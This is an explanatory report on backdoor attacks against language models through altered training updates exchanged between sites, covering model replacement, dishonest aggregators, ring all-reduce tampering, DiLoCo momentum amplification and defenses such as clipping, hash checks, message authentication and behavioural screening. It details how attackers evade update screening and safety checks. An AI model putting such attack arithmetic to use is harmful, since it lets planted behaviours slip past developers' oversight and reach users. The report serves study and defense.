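# Planting backdoors by altering the updates exchanged in multi-site model training

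## What do training sites exchange, and what would tampering with it mean?

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips, and some now spread the training of a single model over data centers hundreds of kilometers apart. Throughout training, the sites must repeatedly send each other what they have computed, in messages that can be as large as the model itself. Because these messages change the model, someone able to alter them in transit could change it too, perhaps to make it worse or to add a hidden behavior that its developer never intended and would not see in the usual training charts. Researchers have studied parts of this problem in related fields, especially federated learning, where many phones, cars or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data.

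### One step of training, on two sites

A language model's behavior depends on a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the training software measures the error, called the loss. The software then computes the gradient, a vector that shows how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to move each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

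The simplest way to divide training among sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and computes a local gradient on its own share of the batch. Before any site changes its weights, the sites combine their gradients using an all-reduce, an operation that takes a vector from every site and returns the sum or average to all of them. Every site then uses this result, called the aggregate, to update its copy of the model in the same way, so the copies stay identical.

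In a small example, two sites train a model with two parameters, both currently 10. Site A computes the gradient (4, −2) and site B computes (2, 6). In a common form of all-reduce, each site averages one position in the gradient. B sends A its first number, 2, and A averages it with its own 4 to get 3. A sends B its second number, −2, and B averages it with its own 6 to get 2. The sites then swap results, so both hold (3, 2). With a step size of 0.1, both subtract (0.3, 0.2) from the parameters, which become 9.7 and 9.8.

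If someone intercepts B's first message and changes it from 2 to 8, site A averages 4 and 8 and sends the result, 6, to B. Both sites end up with a first weight of 9.4 instead of 9.7. Their copies still match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the tampering. If the attacker had instead changed the average that A sends to B in the second exchange, the copies would have differed and the same check would have caught it.

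NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes a three-stage all-reduce for distant sites. The chips within each data center first add up their gradients, the data centers then exchange the totals, and each data center passes the result back to its own chips. The long-distance link therefore carries the total for a whole site. With two equal sites, each total has half the weight in the aggregate, whereas one phone in a federated system may count for a thousandth. The software also cuts the totals into chunks, and each machine handles only its own shard, or part of the parameter list, so a single message need not contain the whole update.

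Training sites can exchange enormous amounts of data. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a feasibility study by the research organization Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites combine their gradients about every five seconds, or roughly 1.8 million times in a hundred days. Each exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second, which requires a connection of 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable. An attacker who wanted to rewrite all of that traffic in transit would need equipment that could process it at the same rate.

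Pipeline parallelism splits the model instead of the data. Site A might hold the first forty layers of an eighty-layer network and site B the last forty. A runs a batch through its layers and sends B the activations, which are the outputs of layer forty. B runs these through its own layers to get the final prediction, computes the loss, and sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which A needs to update its layers. Neither weights nor their gradients cross the link, so an alteration would reach the parameters only indirectly, through the updates each site computes from the altered numbers. NVIDIA favors data and pipeline parallelism for long links because both tolerate delay and limited bandwidth. Tensor parallelism, which splits single matrix multiplications among chips, needs such frequent exchanges that it suits only chips close together.

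Low-communication training, of which Google DeepMind's DiLoCo is a leading example, reduces traffic between sites by letting each one take many training steps on its own before sending an update. The site then sends a pseudo-gradient, which is the change in its weights since the last exchange, instead of a gradient for every step.

### Backdoors and general damage

A backdoor is behavior planted by an attacker that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A coding assistant with a backdoor might work normally until a request contains the trigger, and then write code with a security flaw. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoor can leave the model's scores on them unchanged.

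Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 930 of 1,000 triggered inputs produce the behavior the attacker wanted, the ASR is 93%. The ASR means little without knowing how the model behaves when the trigger is absent. A model that misbehaves just as often without the trigger has a fault but not a backdoor in this sense, and a model that has lost its ordinary abilities is unlikely to reach users.

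Untargeted tampering alters updates to make the model worse in general, with no trigger. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) uses the customary security terms to separate threats to a model's integrity from threats to its availability. A backdoor clearly undermines integrity, since the model still works but its users cannot rely on it. Tampering that keeps a model from learning properly undermines availability. The distinction matters for detection because general damage should eventually show in the measurements developers already take, while a backdoor might not.

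### Three positions for an attacker

An attacker who poisons data adds chosen examples to the training set, for instance by publishing web pages that a developer later collects, but does not alter the training process. Every site then correctly computes its gradient from the poisoned text.

A participant attacker controls one or more of the sites or devices that contribute updates. This is the usual assumption in federated learning. The attacker has the current weights, the training code and a share of the data, and can send any update. In the general attack model of *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, the attacker may also use outside knowledge, such as extra datasets or other participants' updates, and keeps the altered update within some bound to avoid notice.

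An in-transit attacker can read or alter messages between sites but controls no site's data or training code. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a design for federated training of driver-monitoring systems, formally defines this attacker. Its network-level attacker is either passive, storing all traffic to reconstruct private training data, or active, replacing participants' updates with manipulated ones before forwarding them to the server that combines them.

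The literature does not always distinguish malicious participants from attackers who tamper with updates in transit. *FLAegis* (2025), which proposes a defense for federated learning, assumes malicious participants but lists both interception and direct access to a device as ways of altering an update. Grouping them makes some sense because a bad update produces the same bad aggregate whether a participant wrote it or someone substituted it in transit. Experiments with malicious participants therefore provide some evidence about the effects of tampering in transit.

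Findings about malicious participants carry over less well to an attacker on the link when it comes to what the attacker knows and can reach. The attackers in *FLAegis* see their own updates and perhaps those of fellow attackers, but never the honest ones. Someone on the link sees honest updates, and in a two-site run might be able to alter either site's contribution or the finished aggregate. But a participant can test a change on the real model before sending it, while someone with access only to the link starts without a copy of the model.

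Surveys treat attacks on communication as a separate class. Under that heading, *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) mostly covers work on disrupting delivery by cutting bandwidth, delaying responses, or blocking the server. Such interference can slow a model's training and considerably lower its performance, but it cannot write a chosen behavior into the weights, because that requires control over what the messages contain.

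### Who trains one model across several sites

Google DeepMind has published the clearest case. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion parameters in a single completed run across four separate US regions, over long-distance connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At two bytes per number, a full gradient for such a model is 24 gigabytes. Sending it would take about 40 seconds even at 5 gigabits per second, which is too long to do at every step. Douillard points out that existing internet connections between data centers can supply this much bandwidth without custom lines. That means more organizations could train this way, and their updates would probably cross a wider variety of networks. The more striking comparison in the same announcement, 0.84 gigabits per second against 198 for conventional training over eight data centers, comes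 from simulated runs.

NVIDIA trained a larger model, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 340B, over a shorter distance. It split 3,072 GPUs (the processors most used for AI) evenly between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, and the two sites together ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site. This was also a single job with gradients crossing the link, but NVIDIA presents it as a demonstration of speed and reports nothing about the quality of the resulting model.

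Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two of its Fairwater data centers, joined by a dedicated network, with more sites to follow. The company has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft's cloud business Azure, refers to "a network of sites supporting that one job", and the article lists OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams among the intended users. It names no model that the linked sites have trained together, so it shows what Microsoft built the network to do but not whether a frontier model has yet been trained on it.

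The evidence that OpenAI has trained a model across multiple sites is limited. In a video about the training of GPT-4.5, the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that one cluster could not supply the necessary computing power and that "we had to go to multicluster training". *GPT 4.5*, a page of transcribed excerpts with commentary, quotes this passage. A cluster is a group of tightly connected machines, and two clusters can be on the same campus. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) mentions only training on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers" and does not give their locations. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes pretraining in which many GPUs work in lockstep, and places the company's frontier training at Abilene, Texas, and in Fairwater. The networks it describes connect machines inside a cluster, and it does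 not claim that any single job spanned the two places.

Long-distance training has been done with models of 12 billion and 340 billion parameters. Its use for the largest commercial models is plausible but undocumented. Epoch AI notes that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can find enough electricity, and to link distant sites mainly for training runs above about 10 gigawatts.

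### What encryption rules out

An attacker who controls only a well-protected link can delay or block traffic, but cannot read the updates or get an altered one accepted. Encryption makes the messages unreadable, and message authentication, a separate function, lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key that the attacker doesn't have. The receiver computes the tag again and discards the message if the two differ, as they will if even one bit has changed.

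Encryption alone would not prevent tampering. In *SecureDrive-FL*, participants encrypt the sensitive part of their updates with a public key, but the active attacker encrypts a crafted update with the same key and sends it in place of the original. Preventing this substitution requires proof of who sent the message.

The training software may not supply either protection. According to the *Security Policy* of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building and training models, the library's functions for distributed training send messages unencrypted and include no authorization protocol, for the sake of speed. The developers intend these functions for internal networks only, and warn that anyone with access to such a network can run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. An intruder with this access has simpler ways to corrupt a model than altering gradients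 in transit.

The network then has to provide the protection, and between large data centers it often does. *Does Azure GRS replicate data securely?* (2023), an answer on a Microsoft forum, says that Azure by default encrypts all traffic within and between its regions with MACsec, a standard that also authenticates each data frame. Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* also gives MACsec as the method for traffic between data centers that leaves premises Microsoft controls. The article on Fairwater does not mention encryption, but Microsoft probably did not exempt its most valuable traffic from a default that it says adds no measurable delay.

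MACsec, however, protects traffic only between one network device and the next. Each device decrypts the data it receives and encrypts it again before sending it on, so the data is readable inside the device. To tamper with updates in transit, an attacker therefore needs an unprotected link, stolen keys, or a compromised device that handles the traffic in readable form. Compromising such a device is a serious intrusion, though a lesser one than taking control of a training site. If the training machines encrypted and authenticated their traffic end to end, compromising a switch between them would no longer be enough, and the attacker would have to compromise one of the machines or steal its keys.

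There is no known public case of anyone altering the updates sent between sites in a large training run, and no known published experiment has tried it on such a run. Papers such as *SecureDrive-FL* define this attacker, but the experiments that come closest to measuring what it could achieve mostly make the attacker one of the participants instead.

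## What changes when the attacker can alter the whole aggregate?

When a server averages a hundred updates, a backdoor that a participant hides in one of them reaches the shared model at a hundredth of its strength. An attacker who alters the average itself avoids this dilution and also acts after the point where most published defenses check for tampering. However, all training sites should end each step with the same aggregate, so they can detect some kinds of tampering by comparing their copies.

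### How one participant can replace the model

In federated averaging, a server sends the current weights, G, to m participants chosen from a total of n. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns new weights, L. The server then computes the next version of the shared model:

new G = G + (η/n) × [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (Lₘ − G)]

The global learning rate, η, controls how far the shared model moves in each round. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, asked what one participant would have to send to turn the shared model into a model X of the attacker's choosing. Putting X on the left-hand side and solving for the attacker's own weights gives:

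Lₘ = G + (n/η) × (X − G) − [the sum of the honest participants' changes]

The attacker can't see the honest sites' changes, but late in training these are small and largely cancel out, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero. The attacker then trains a backdoored model, takes its difference from the current shared model, and multiplies that difference by n/η. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

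Suppose there are 100 participants, η is 1, and the server picks ten participants per round. One parameter of the shared model is 10, and the backdoor requires it to be 10.5. If the attacker sends 10.5, the change of 0.5 shrinks to 0.005 in the shared model. To get the full 0.5, the attacker has to send 60, a change of 50. If the nine honest participants' changes add up to 0.2, they contribute another 0.002, and the parameter ends at 10.502.

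The factor depends on how the system averages as well as on the number of participants. If η equals n/m, the formula becomes a plain average of the participants in that round and the factor is m, or 2 for two data centers with equal weight. An attacker at one of a few large sites therefore needs little of the multiplication that makes model replacement conspicuous among thousands of phones. However, the formula adds the average directly to the weights, while large pretraining runs normally pass it through an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. A doubled update would therefore not produce exactly X.

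Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. The first was classifying images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 simulated participants and a network of 2.7 million parameters. The backdoor made the network label cars with a particular feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. The second was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with 83,293 participants, each holding one user's posts, and a model of 10 million parameters. The backdoor made the model complete a certain sentence with a word the attacker had chosen. The scaling factor was about 100 in both tasks.

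When a single attacker took part in a single round, the ASR immediately rose to almost 100%, then gradually fell as honest training continued. Accuracy on the ordinary task did not drop. An attacker who only poisoned local data, without scaling the update, failed to plant a backdoor in one round. On the word-prediction task, scaling factors well below 100 still gave a high ASR, so the scaling did not have to be exact.

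Bagdasaryan and colleagues also let attackers take part repeatedly. In the word-prediction task, they report that 8 compromised participants out of 80,000 were enough for an attack success rate of 50%, compared with 400 for data poisoning. Their results section gives different figures, 0.01% of participants against 2.5%, which would mean about 2,000 for data poisoning. On either count, attackers who controlled only the data needed at least 50 times as many participants as those who controlled the update. These models were thousands of times smaller than the ones companies have trained across distant sites, so the experiments are better evidence for the arithmetic of averaging than for the success rate to expect in a large language model.

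### Altering the update after the sites combine it

In the example with 100 participants, someone who changes the average after the server has computed it needs to add 0.5 rather than 50, because no further averaging dilutes the change. Similarly, Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that an unscaled update is enough to introduce a backdoor in systems that apply each participant's update directly to the shared model, without averaging.

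The change also escapes any defense that compares participants' updates with one another. Such defenses reject or shrink updates that are unusually large or point in an unusual direction. If the attacker alters the aggregate after the updates are combined, the updates themselves are unaltered and the comparison finds nothing wrong. To notice the change, someone would have to recompute the aggregate from the original updates and compare the two.

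In ring all-reduce, a common way of combining gradients without a server, each site exchanges data only with its neighbors and sees running totals for parts of the gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing* (2025) points out that this partial view makes malicious and honest updates hard to tell apart. In its example, a compromised participant changes one number in its gradient from −10 to −200, and its neighbor receives no separate copy of the other participants' updates to compare it with. Defenses designed for a central server would need extra traffic to work here.

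The attackers in the 2018 experiments could not control how the server combined updates. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment with an attacker who could, in *When the Aggregator Cheats*. They assumed a dishonest server that follows the training procedure until the last round, then fine-tunes the combined model to add a backdoor before releasing it. In a medical setting, for example, the model would answer questions normally but recommend a particular clinic when the trigger appeared.

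The server has no access to the participants' data, and the attack worked less well when invented or public data took its place. Zhu and colleagues compared these options using Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, and four participants. With invented medical questions and answers, the ASR reached 93%, but the quality of ordinary answers, as graded by another language model, fell from 7.69 out of 10 to 4.67. A public medical dataset gave an ASR of only 32% and also damaged quality. With the participants' real data, the ASR was 95% and quality fell only to 7.47. The full attack therefore reconstructed approximate training text from the gradients that participants had sent. Reconstructing text from 5% to 20% of the gradients was enough for an ASR of nearly 100% with little loss of quality.

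Being able to change the combined model was not enough to plant a backdoor that would pass unnoticed, because the attacker also needed to know what data the model was learning from. The server had other advantages that an attacker on a network link might lack, including the complete model and the chance to train it before sending it out. Zhu and colleagues planted the backdoor at the end of training because they expected later honest updates to weaken an earlier one, so we can infer little from their result about a change made in the middle of pretraining.

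### When tampering makes the sites disagree

A dishonest server can send the same altered model to every site. In the earlier two-site example, an attacker on the link managed this only by altering the first exchange. A larger ring is similar, but a late alteration can reach several sites.

*On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) describes ring all-reduce among four workers, each of which sends data only to the next worker in the circle. The first phase, reduce-scatter, adds up the numbers, and the second, all-gather, distributes the totals.

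For example, sites 1 to 4 might hold 4, 2, 3 and −1 at one position in the gradient. In the first phase, site 1 sends 4 to site 2, which adds 2 and sends 6 to site 3. Site 3 adds 3 and sends 9 to site 4, which adds −1 to get the total, 8. Other positions start at other points in the ring, so each site finishes the total for a quarter of the gradient. In the second phase, site 4 sends the 8 to site 1, site 1 forwards it to site 2, and site 2 forwards it to site 3, with each site keeping a copy. Each site then divides by four to get the average, 2.

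Now suppose an attacker adds 12 to one of these messages. The sites end up with the following totals:

| Altered message | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| First phase, site 2 to site 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second phase, site 4 to site 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Second phase, site 1 to site 2 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Second phase, site 2 to site 3 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 8 |

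An alteration in the first phase enters the total before any site copies it, so the models again stay identical. An alteration in the second phase reaches only the sites further along the ring, and at least one site keeps the correct total.

In this example, the added 12 changes the average by 3, because the sites divide the sum by four at the end. If the software instead divides each site's numbers before adding them, the added 12 changes the average by the full 12. Averaging therefore shrinks the attacker's change by a factor no greater than the number of sites.

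The sites can detect a disagreement with little overhead by comparing short fingerprints, or hashes, of their weights over an authenticated channel. Because the second phase only copies finished totals, honest sites should have exactly the same numbers, with no rounding differences. The check doesn't have to run at every step, because with a simple optimizer, later honest updates move every copy by the same amount and leave any gap between two copies in place.

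However, a majority vote would be a poor way to resolve the disagreement. When the attacker alters the first message of the second phase, three of the four sites hold the wrong total and outvote the one site with the right total. It would be safer to treat any mismatch as an alarm and repeat the calculation from the last point where the copies agreed.

Comparing copies does not protect the first phase, so sites also need to check the calculation. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) proposes a way to do this when training among strangers on the internet, where any computer that combines updates might be dishonest. It uses butterfly all-reduce, in which each computer combines one part of the gradient for all the others. The computers then test the combined result against a random vector, and the design prevents a dishonest computer from choosing a change that the test would miss.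 For sites that trust each other and worry only about the link, message authentication is simpler and protects both phases.

### Can a defender screen out a bad update?

Much of the research since 2018 is about detecting bad updates on a server that receives each site's update separately. This work is relevant when an attacker replaces one site's update before the sites combine them.

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) gave the attacker control of one of ten participants. The attacker tried to make the shared model misclassify a single chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker, and multiplied its update by ten to offset the averaging. After three rounds, the model assigned high confidence to the wrong label, but it still learned to classify other clothing well.

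Bhagoji and colleagues then considered two checks a server might run on a participant's update. One measures the model's accuracy with only that update applied, and the other measures how far the update lies from everyone else's. Both could expose the simple attack, but a malicious update designed with these checks in mind avoided detection in almost every round. The attack also worked against two aggregation rules meant to resist bad participants: Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbors, and a rule that takes the median of each parameter instead of the mean.

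Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that this attack was weaker than theirs because it affected one picture rather than every input with a given feature, had to continue in every round, and did not converge on large networks. But they agreed that robust aggregation was a poor solution. In their word-prediction test, median aggregation lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even with no attacker. Krum made backdooring easier, since an attacker only had to submit a backdoored model close to the current one and the server might adopt it whole.

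Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic about defenses in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They noted that model replacement depends on a very large update, so the server can use norm clipping, which limits the size, or norm, of every update before averaging. An update a hundred times too large shrinks to roughly normal size, and averaging then dilutes it as usual.

"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" tested clipping on images of digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with a backdoor that made the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. Unlike in earlier studies, honest participants could hold correctly labeled examples of the same digits. Limiting updates to about one and a half times the size of most honest ones stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, even though the attacker knew the limit. A looser limit failed alone but helped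 when the server also added a little random noise. Without any defense, the attack became much less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of participants.

An independent reproduction, *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), found less protection for text. On handwritten digits, the attack reached an ASR of about 88% without a defense, and clipping with noise reduced it to 16%. On Reddit comments, clipping left the ASR at 60% to 70% for three backdoors. On tweets labeled by sentiment, clipping reduced it to 43%, and adding noise brought it to 35%. The text results are more relevant to developers of language models than the digit results.

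The reassuring finding about small numbers of attackers doesn't apply to training across a handful of data centers. If one of two sites is compromised, half of the participants are attackers. Clipping each site's update can't limit a change to the aggregate, because it happens before the updates are combined. The sites could also clip the aggregate, but this would shrink its honest and malicious parts together.

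Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues argued in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) that a well-chosen backdoor could defeat these defenses. They used natural but rare inputs, such as photographs of one airline's planes. Honest participants hardly ever have such inputs, so their training does little to correct the errors the attacker trains into the model. The attack became weaker when the researchers gave some honest participants correctly labeled examples.

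Wang and colleagues tested this on five image and text tasks, usually with one attacker every ten rounds. Attackers who kept their updates within carefully chosen size limits got past clipping, Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several updates, and a defense based on a geometric median. Attackers who could only poison their data did worse and generally failed against Krum. Adding noise to the shared model suppressed the backdoor but reduced ordinary accuracy. As a side effect, Krum never accepted updates from the ten honest participants who held correctly labeled pictures of the same airline's planes.

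They also proved several general results about backdoors. The first concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model after a tiny change. If a network is vulnerable to them, a small change to its weights can, under certain technical conditions, produce a backdoor. The size of the weight change is at most proportional to the size of the input change. Since nobody knows how to eliminate adversarial examples, this suggests that nobody can guarantee that a small change to a network's weights won't create a backdoor.

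Wang and colleagues also showed that detecting a backdoor can be hard. Even when a defender has a function that gives the correct answer for every possible input, deciding whether the finished network always agrees with it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. A backdoor can also occupy such a tiny region of the possible inputs that a search guided by gradients would almost certainly miss it.

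These proofs apply to the finished model, so they hold however the backdoor got there, including through an altered aggregate. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a detector could still catch most backdoors people actually build. It also doesn't apply to a defender who has other evidence, such as authenticated copies of the original messages. Later attack research, including Neurotoxin, turned to making backdoors last longer.

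### The same problem in language models

*Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) started with three language models that already had safety training and let a single malicious participant join their further training. The participant's backdoor made the shared model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

The server ran two tests on each model it received. The Task Performance Check rejected updates that did poorly on ordinary tasks, and Malicious Output Scrutiny prompted the model with harmful questions to see whether it would answer them. Both tests worked against simple attacks, but they caught only 7% of malicious updates from the attack designed to evade them, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. An earlier workshop version reported an ASR above 70% and detection below 5% on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

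Tang and colleagues had in mind low-communication training, such as DiLoCo, so their result is more relevant to data centers than experiments with phones are. But the attacker was a participant who could train a model privately and submit it, and the task was to undo safety training in a finished model. The experiment doesn't show that someone could insert the same behavior in transit during pretraining.

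Their two tests have an advantage over comparing updates because they examine how a model behaves. Developers could therefore also run them on the combined model to check for tampering with the aggregate, but the low detection rate suggests that the tests would not be enough.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied a network with no common aggregate. Sixteen computers fine-tuned a language model together. Each exchanged only its adapter, a small set of added weights, with three neighbors and averaged the adapters it received with its own. One attacker trained its adapter to make the model refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger.

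The backdoor spread to nodes that never trained on a poisoned example. Across two models and two datasets, the attacker's neighbors reached an average ASR of 48% to 63% after 24 rounds, although results varied widely between repeated runs. In one setting, the worst-affected honest node reached 78%, compared with a refusal rate of 5% without an attacker. For about the first ten rounds, the ASR barely differed from that of a run with no backdoor, and then it climbed quickly. The loss on ordinary text did not reveal the attack. In the same setting, it finished at 1.236 without any defense and 1.239 when the nodes rejected every malicious adapter.

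The paper's defense, CHORUS, has each node prompt the adapters it receives and look for signs of a planted refusal. Nodes that received the same adapter share their findings and vote. This reduced the average ASR among the attacker's neighbors to 2.2% or less and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, but training took three to four times as long. Because CHORUS looks specifically for refusals, these results don't show that it would find other backdoors, such as one that inserts flawed code.

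An attacker on one link would pose another problem, because the vote assumes that every neighbor received the same adapter. If the attacker altered only the copy sent to one neighbor, two honest neighbors with clean copies could outvote that neighbor if it became suspicious. CHORUS has a second test that each node judges for itself, which might still catch the change. Comparing hashes of the adapter before voting would reveal the difference. Comparing the nodes' finished models would not help, because each node in this kind of network averages with a different set of neighbors, so honest models differ anyway.

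## Do rare, large updates give an attacker more leverage?

In low-communication training, each site takes tens or hundreds of steps between exchanges, so altering one message can change the model far more than altering one gradient would in ordinary data-parallel training. Much of this extra leverage arises because the rule that applies the updates doesn't limit how far a single error can move a weight. But sites also send far fewer messages, which gives an attacker fewer to alter and makes it practical for a developer to authenticate and keep all of them.

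### How DiLoCo combines the sites' work

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained language models of 60 million to 400 million parameters, usually with eight workers. Each worker is a group of chips in one place, such as a data center. All workers start a round with the same shared weights, and each trains on its own data for 500 steps, using AdamW as the inner optimizer. The workers then average their pseudo-gradients. A worker's pseudo-gradient is its weights at the start of the round minus its weights at the end. An outer optimizer uses this average to update the shared weights for the next round.

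The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each update over into later rounds. It keeps a running total for every weight, called the momentum buffer. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, who studied the same rule with a single worker, write it as:

b ← μb + s

w ← w − η(μb + s)

Here s is the averaged pseudo-gradient, b is the buffer, w is the weight, μ is the momentum and η is the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues chose μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7 for their 2023 experiments.

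Suppose two sites share a weight of 10 and the buffer is empty. After 500 local steps, site A has 9.6 and site B has 9.8, so their pseudo-gradients are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. The buffer becomes 0.3, and the weight falls by 0.7 × (0.27 + 0.3), or 0.399, to 9.601. If the next round's average is only 0.1, the weight still falls by 0.303, because the buffer holds most of the first update.

The main 2023 experiment had 128 rounds of 500 steps, and its workers exchanged updates once per round. Ordinary data-parallel training would have needed 64,000 exchanges. According to *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025), each exchange requires exactly as much communication as one data-parallel step, and the saving comes from exchanging updates less often.

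### What the later versions changed

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, spread this traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanging the fragments at different times. This cut the peak load by a factor of eight in a 24-layer model. The workers kept training while a fragment was in transit. They also sent each number in four bits, and the team saw no sign that this harmed the model. When the team trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens (pieces of words), the workers exchanged 11 terabytes in total. Data-parallel training reached the same loss but exchanged 4,418 terabytes.

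In both designs, every worker has to take part in every exchange, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this requirement by adding a central synchronizer, or syncer, which holds the shared weights and the momentum buffer. The syncer collects a fragment from each available site, merges them, applies the outer rule and sends the result back, and each site overwrites its copy of the fragment. The syncer can proceed once a minimum number of sites, called the quorum, has reported. In most experiments the quorum was one, although the syncer usually waited briefly for others. The syncer gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens since the last exchange.

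The team simulated how much bandwidth a model with 5 billion parameters would need to keep its chips busy 95% of the time, if each training step took one second. The figures are in gigabits per second:

| Method | Two data centers | Eight data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 113 | 198 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, four-bit updates | 0.49 | 0.84 |

At hundreds of gigabits per second, rewriting this traffic in transit takes specialized equipment. At less than one, an ordinary server could do it.

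### How far one error moves a weight

Suppose an attacker adds an error δ to the averaged pseudo-gradient for one weight in a single round. Both the buffer and the current update contain δ, so the weight immediately moves by η(1 + μ)δ. In the next round the buffer still holds μδ, which moves the weight by another ημ²δ, and each later movement is μ times the one before. If nothing corrects the error, the movements add up to ηδ/(1 − μ). *AutoLoCo* (2026) gives the same factor, η/(1 − μ), for the steady response of this rule to a constant input.

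With DiLoCo's settings, the weight moves by 1.33δ at once and 7δ in total. Just over half of the total arrives within six rounds and 90% within 21 rounds, or about 10,500 local steps. Other published settings give smaller totals:

| Settings | η | μ | Moved at once | Moved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging of weights | 1 | 0 | 1δ | 1δ |
| DiLoCo | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.33δ | 7δ |
| Streaming DiLoCo, if μ is also 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.76δ | 4δ |
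| SNOO, one of its runs | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.4δ | 3.2δ |

Nesterov momentum can be written in more than one way. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes DiLoCo with the same settings but an older version of the momentum, due to Sutskever. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions. In Sutskever's version, the stored weight moves by only 0.7δ at first, but it still moves 7δ in total.

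The outer rule multiplies every site's update by the same factor of seven, so the attacker gains no advantage over the honest sites. However, the factor offsets the dilution from averaging. If the attacker alters one of eight sites' messages by δ, the average changes by δ/8 and the weight eventually moves by 0.875δ. With two sites, the weight moves by 3.5δ.

Ordinary data-parallel training usually passes the averaged gradient through Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v:

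m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Kallusky and colleagues use the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 in their AdamW baseline. If an attacker makes one gradient entry enormous for a single step, m becomes about 0.1g and √v about 0.224g. AdamW divides m by √v, so the weight moves by about 0.45 learning rates whether the entry was a thousand or a million times too large. The movement then shrinks by a factor of 0.9/√0.95, or about 0.92, at each later step, so the weight moves about 5.8 learning rates in total. This calculation leaves out later honest gradients and the correction Adam makes for its first few steps.

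The error also keeps honest gradients from changing the weight much while v is still inflated. If the error was a thousand times the usual size, this lasts for about 200 steps.

Kallusky and colleagues trained their AdamW baseline with a learning rate of 0.0003, at which one altered gradient could move a weight by at most 0.0018. An altered pseudo-gradient has no such limit. An error of 0.01 in the pseudo-gradient would move the weight by 0.07 in total, and an attacker would have to alter at least 40 per-step gradients to match that. The error need not look unusual, since 500 steps of honest training at the same learning rate could move a weight by as much as 0.15.

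An attacker also has more control over the direction of the change. Adam rescales every entry by that weight's own history, so the change in the model points in a different direction from the error. A pseudo-gradient is already a change in weights, and the outer rule multiplies all of its entries by the same number. Using Adam as the outer optimizer too would restore the ceiling, but when Douillard and colleagues tried this in 2023, it performed poorly and was unstable.

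How much the rarity of updates matters depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can alter a single message gains a lot from rare updates, because the message carries 500 steps of learning instead of one, but controlling a link for an hour lets an attacker interfere with an hour of training under either method. In the 2023 design, which exchanged updates every few minutes, a very short intrusion might catch no message.

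### What the quorum and the weighting add

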